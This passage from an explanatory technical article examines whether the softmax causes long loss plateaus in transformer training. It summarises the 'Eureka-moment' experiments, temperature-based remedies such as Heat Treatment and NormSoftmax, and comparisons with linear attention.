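Some of the improvement may come from selection, because the researchers picked the 16 heads that helped most on the same prompt. The experiment also compares only the last checkpoint without the ability and the first with it, and checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training. It shows that attention was the missing part shortly before the ability appeared, but not what had held the model back until then.

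### Is the softmax to blame?

*Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues, 2024), which led Gopalani and Hu to avoid the softmax, studied tasks with a hidden intermediate step. In the main task, an image contains two handwritten digits, each a 1 or a 2, and two items of clothing. If the digits match, the model has to classify the item at the top right, and otherwise the one at the bottom left. The model is trained only on the final answer, so it has to learn the role of the digits itself.

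A model that ignores the digits and picks an item at random can reach an accuracy of 40% to 55%. Vision transformers with seven layers typically stayed at this level for many epochs and then suddenly improved to about 90%, a jump that Hoffmann and colleagues call a Eureka-moment. Some runs did not make this jump within the 300 epochs of training. A convolutional network of similar size solved the task within about three epochs.

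In the transformers that failed, simple classifiers trained on the internal vectors could identify each digit in every layer, but not which item of clothing the model should classify. These transformers attended mainly to the clothing and spread a small amount of attention almost evenly across the digits. In the first layer, the gradients for the key and query matrices were about three to ten times smaller than those for the value matrix.

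Hoffmann and colleagues trace this to the softmax. The score gradient contains the factor aₜ, so a token that receives very little attention has little influence on learning where to attend. Their remedies change the temperature, which divides the scores before the softmax and is usually 8 here. Reducing it to ⅓ makes differences between scores 24 times as large, so attention becomes less uniform and more of the gradient reaches the keys and queries.

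They also tried raising the temperature gradually from ⅓ to 8 over the first half of training, which they call Heat Treatment. They took a third remedy, NormSoftmax, from earlier work by Jiang and colleagues. It divides the scores by their own spread whenever that spread is smaller than the set temperature. For comparison, in one set of runs they kept the softmax unchanged and rescaled the gradients for the key, query and value matrices to the same size. In a harder version of the task, the digits and the clothing could also swap places within each row.

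| Method | Main task: successful runs | Average epoch of the jump | Harder version: successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax, temperature 8 | 7 of 10 | 207 | 0 of 4 |
| Temperature 40 | 3 of 10 | 175 | Not reported |
| Rescaled gradients | 10 of 10 | 119 | 0 of 4 |
| Heat Treatment | 10 of 10 | 74 | 1 of 4 |
| Temperature ⅓ | 10 of 10 | 67 | 1 of 4 |
| NormSoftmax, temperature 8 | 10 of 10 | 28 | 3 of 4 |

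A temperature of 40 looks faster than the standard setting, although it failed more often, because the averages include only successful runs. NormSoftmax also made training far less sensitive to the step size. Across nine step-size schedules with four runs each, it succeeded in all 36 runs, while the standard softmax succeeded in only four. When trained for 3,000 epochs instead of 300, however, the standard transformer solved the main task in all four runs under every schedule, so the standard softmax delayed learning but did not prevent it.

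Rescaling the gradients failed on the harder version. Hoffmann and colleagues explain that most of the gradient for the keys comes from the clothing, and enlarging the whole gradient does not change that proportion. Their optimiser, AdamW, also largely cancels any constant factor in a weight's gradient. The imbalance between digits and clothing is therefore a more convincing explanation for the delay than small gradients alone.

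The same remedies also helped a one-layer transformer on a task with no images. The model receives four numbers and has to return the third if exactly one of the first two is even, and the fourth otherwise. The standard softmax succeeded in three of five runs, Heat Treatment in four and NormSoftmax in all five. NormSoftmax also made the sudden drop in loss come earlier when the researchers trained the language model RoBERTa on Wikipedia. But no method solved a version of the image task in which the model had to sort four different digits into two groups.

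Gopalani and Hu show that a plateau does not require a softmax. Their linear-attention model has none, yet its loss stays flat until attention has moved towards the right tokens. Linear attention has its own source of delay, the product of small value, key and query weights. The softmax can still add to the delay, since the plateau became longer when Gopalani and Hu put it back into their model.

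The success of the remedies is weaker evidence that the softmax causes the delay than it first appears, because dividing scores by a smaller number would also strengthen linear attention, both in its effect on the output and in the gradient it receives. Gopalani and Hu shortened the plateau in a model without softmax by making a similar change, multiplying the correct weights by 10. Hoffmann and colleagues did not train a linear-attention model on their tasks, so it is unknown how much of the delay on those tasks comes from the softmax.

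Removing the softmax can also make training less stable. In the in-context learning experiments of *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025), some linear models failed from certain random starts and had to be restarted, while training with softmax attention was more stable. The choice of attention may also affect how abrupt the change is, as in the copying task of Lavie and colleagues, but they compared finished models, so their results do not show how long the loss stays flat during a single run with either kind.
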